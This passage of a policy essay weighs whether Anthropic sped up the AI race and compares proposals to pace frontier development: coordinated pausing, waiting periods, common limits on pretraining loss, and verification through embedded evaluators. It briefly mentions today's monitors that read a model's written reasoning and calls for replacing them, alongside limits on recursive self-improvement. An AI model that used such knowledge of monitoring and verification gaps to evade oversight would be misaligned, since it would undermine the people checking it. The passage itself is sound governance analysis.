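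Some critics trace the acceleration to before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of Anthropic's other founders worked on those models or on the 2020 paper that showed that language models improve predictably with scale. These critics argue that no other company was ready to spend so much on language models, and that Google's leaders turned down requests to do so until ChatGPT alarmed them. Amodei had also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and it then made the models useful enough to sell.

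This history gives serious reason to doubt that powerful AI was coming anyway, at least on the same schedule. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own effect, because OpenAI would have had GPT-3 even if Amodei and his colleagues had never left. OpenAI also set off the industry's rush by launching ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding its own chatbot back.

Zarkesh makes the most direct accusation about the period since then, claiming that Anthropic pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. The claim is plausible, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI to declare a "code red" and bring forward a launch. But in that case the pressure came from Google. If any strong competitor has this effect, Anthropic's contribution is the pressure it adds to what Google, OpenAI and others already put on each other.

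Amodei concedes some acceleration. Besides his argument about authoritarian states, he replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that carefully built AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. CA23 adds, in Anthropic's favour, that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

The replies are more persuasive as a case for keeping Anthropic open in 2026 than for founding it in 2021. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would carry on, and governments would lose a large company that argues for regulation. That doesn't show that founding Anthropic made the world safer, because without it there might have been one fewer company at the frontier for the past five years.

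People also disagree about how much Anthropic's upward pull on rivals' safety practices is worth. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz's article on the July letter, quotes at length from comments in which Soares dismissed human security measures as futile once recursive self-improvement really begins. Someone who believes that will give Anthropic almost no credit for better filters and audits at OpenAI, and will count every month of acceleration as a loss. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, so he values the same improvements much more. Better data on how rivals behaved would not settle this disagreement.

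### What evidence could separate the two effects

New measurements of pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text before any later training, give an early indication of when any acceleration happened. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 OpenAI models that Pachocki listed. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

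OpenAI's acceleration began in February 2026, too early for Mythos to have started it. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models that month but did not reveal Mythos to the public until 7 April, and OpenAI must have started training the models it released in February well before then. Anthropic's earlier success with software engineers, Google's models, larger chip supplies or AI's growing help with research could have contributed. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

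Comparing rivals with each other might reveal more, because the two effects should reach different companies. If recruitment spreads safety practices, the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should adopt them first, and if lost sales make rivals hurry, those that lose the most customers to Claude should speed up most. Hill and Stein made a similar comparison with the structural genomics groups.

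The order in which frameworks appeared fits the recruitment theory, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind have competed for safety-minded researchers much longer than Meta or xAI has. But OpenAI and DeepMind also had founders who worried about AI from the start, which could explain the order too. Anthropic could help show which explanation is right by publishing what its recruits said about their reasons and when rivals changed their policies. Rivals' internal records would be better evidence. For example, a memo proposing a safety measure because candidates kept asking about it would support Amodei, while a memo moving computing power out of safety work after a Claude launch would support his critics.

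Anthropic's slowdown also tests how rivals respond to caution. In Gan's model, two racing labs slow down when a third holds back. If OpenAI and Google introduce a waiting period like Anthropic's in the next few months, before any law requires it, that would be strong evidence for the race to the top. If they use the six weeks to pull ahead, that would be evidence for inaction risk. If they do neither, Anthropic probably has less influence in either direction than both sides believe.

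Amodei's pacing proposal is meant to gain about a year, which gives a way to judge the size of the acceleration, though he didn't present it as one. If competition with Anthropic has brought very powerful AI forward by a year, the company has already used up about as much time as the proposal would gain. Nobody has published a good estimate of how far that competition has brought it forward.

### Agreements that would bind every developer

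If rivals follow a good example only slowly, a leader that wants to slow down a lot needs them to slow down at the same time. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) described a way to do this before the current alarm. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses certain research and notifies other developers, which pause related work too. They resume only after they have analysed the danger and reached certain safety thresholds.

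A scheme that required every company to pause when one found a danger would remove the leader's main reason not to pause. The developer in front is likely to discover a new danger first, and it alone would have to stop under an ordinary policy. But every company would have a reason to avoid tests that might stop the whole industry, so outsiders would need to run the tests or watch them closely.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This made it easier to sign, and 1,224 employees of frontier companies did so at first.

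| Company | Signatures early on | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are approximate because they rely on employee counts from LinkedIn. Senior people, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed at a much higher rate. Mowshowitz noted xAI's absence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

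The signatories wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is useful evidence because they work at several rival companies and see the pressure from inside. It seems to conflict with Karnofsky's view that some developers race because they want to, but both can be true, since fewer than one in ten employees signed even at Anthropic.

Companies may not be able to make such an agreement among themselves. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI named this as one difficulty when he signed. Amodei also wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

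### Waiting periods and common limits

In November, Amodei outlined five things he wants in federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. The speed limit would make Anthropic's 14-day wait compulsory and lengthen it to between 60 and 90 days.

A waiting period delays every company at the same stage, so it can leave their order unchanged. A company three months ahead starts its wait three months before its rival does, and both lose about the same amount of time. But if a law copied Anthropic's rule and covered only models that advance the frontier, a follower whose new model matched the leader's would not have to wait and would gain on the leader with every generation.

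Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling." States could go further in most areas, and companies that comply could still be sued. This position is stronger than the one Anthropic seemed to take in its leaked draft bill, which would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

In OpenAI's proposal, Pachocki instead wants developers to agree on common limits, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He would define the limits partly by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Altman called the publication OpenAI's most important in a while and suggested that it could help companies carry out the White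 House Accord.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and its best unreleased model scores 0.73. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 48 percent. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at scores between about 0.70 and 0.68, or probabilities of roughly 50 to 51 percent, but says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

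At the rate Cotra and Denain measured since February, OpenAI would go from 0.73 to 0.70 in about ten weeks and to 0.68 in about four months. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken more than 16 months, and reaching 0.68 more than two years. If companies want a limit in that range, they don't have long to agree on it.

If every company obeyed a common limit, no rival could overtake the leader, but the leader would still lose its lead. It would reach the limit first and stop, and its rivals would then catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Trent objects that pacing "functions like a moat" for the companies that propose it. A waiting period could work that way because it preserves the existing order, but a common limit would give trailing companies time to catch up, though it would still stop a newcomer from jumping ahead.

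| Proposal | What it would restrict | Effect on the leader's lead | What outsiders would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Research related to a newly found danger | Mostly keeps it | Test results, and whether the paused work has stopped |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next one | Keeps it if followers wait too | Which models researchers are using |
| Common limit on loss | Pretraining beyond an agreed score | Loses it while waiting at the limit | Loss on a comparable text, and progress from later training |
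| White House Accord | Nothing about speed | No direct effect | Whether companies meet the safety standards |

### What outsiders would have to verify

A limit on pretraining loss misses gains from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At the usual pace, a 22-point gain takes about 19 months, and a limit on loss would not have detected any of it.

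Mowshowitz similarly observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan warns that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to look for better training methods, then advance rapidly once the limit rose.

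A common limit on loss is also hard to apply across companies, because their models split text into different numbers of pieces, called tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.72, for a total of 216. A rival's model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 400 tokens has an average loss of only 0.54. The rival would seem to have passed a limit of 0.70 long ago, while the first company would not yet have reached it.

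Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but the companies would also have to use the same text. OpenAI measures its models on its own private code. A neutral body could run the test on a secret collection of text, provided that nobody could train on that text and the companies let the body test every large model they had.

Verifying limits on training and internal use requires evaluators inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could see whether a team had started a large training run, how much computing power went to reinforcement learning, and which model its researchers were using during a waiting period. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this view.

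The White House Accord could help build that system. The companies are due to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. If the auditors get enough access to check compliance with those standards, they may later be able to do the same for a speed limit. But a company that found a limit too burdensome could leave the Accord.

The US government might not need to wait for better tools. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction can build AI above a set level of capability, and suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. The group believes the government could already impose such controls on American companies "with essentially no further preparation", though preparing would help. According to Axios, the obstacles are that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on optimism about AI and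 that American officials fear giving up the lead to China.

Domestic limits could last for months before Chinese developers caught up, but probably not for years. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China, and Mowshowitz agrees that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. An agreement with China would be much harder to verify than one among American companies, because inspectors would have to know where large collections of AI chips were and what they were running. By November, the White House had taken steps with China toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
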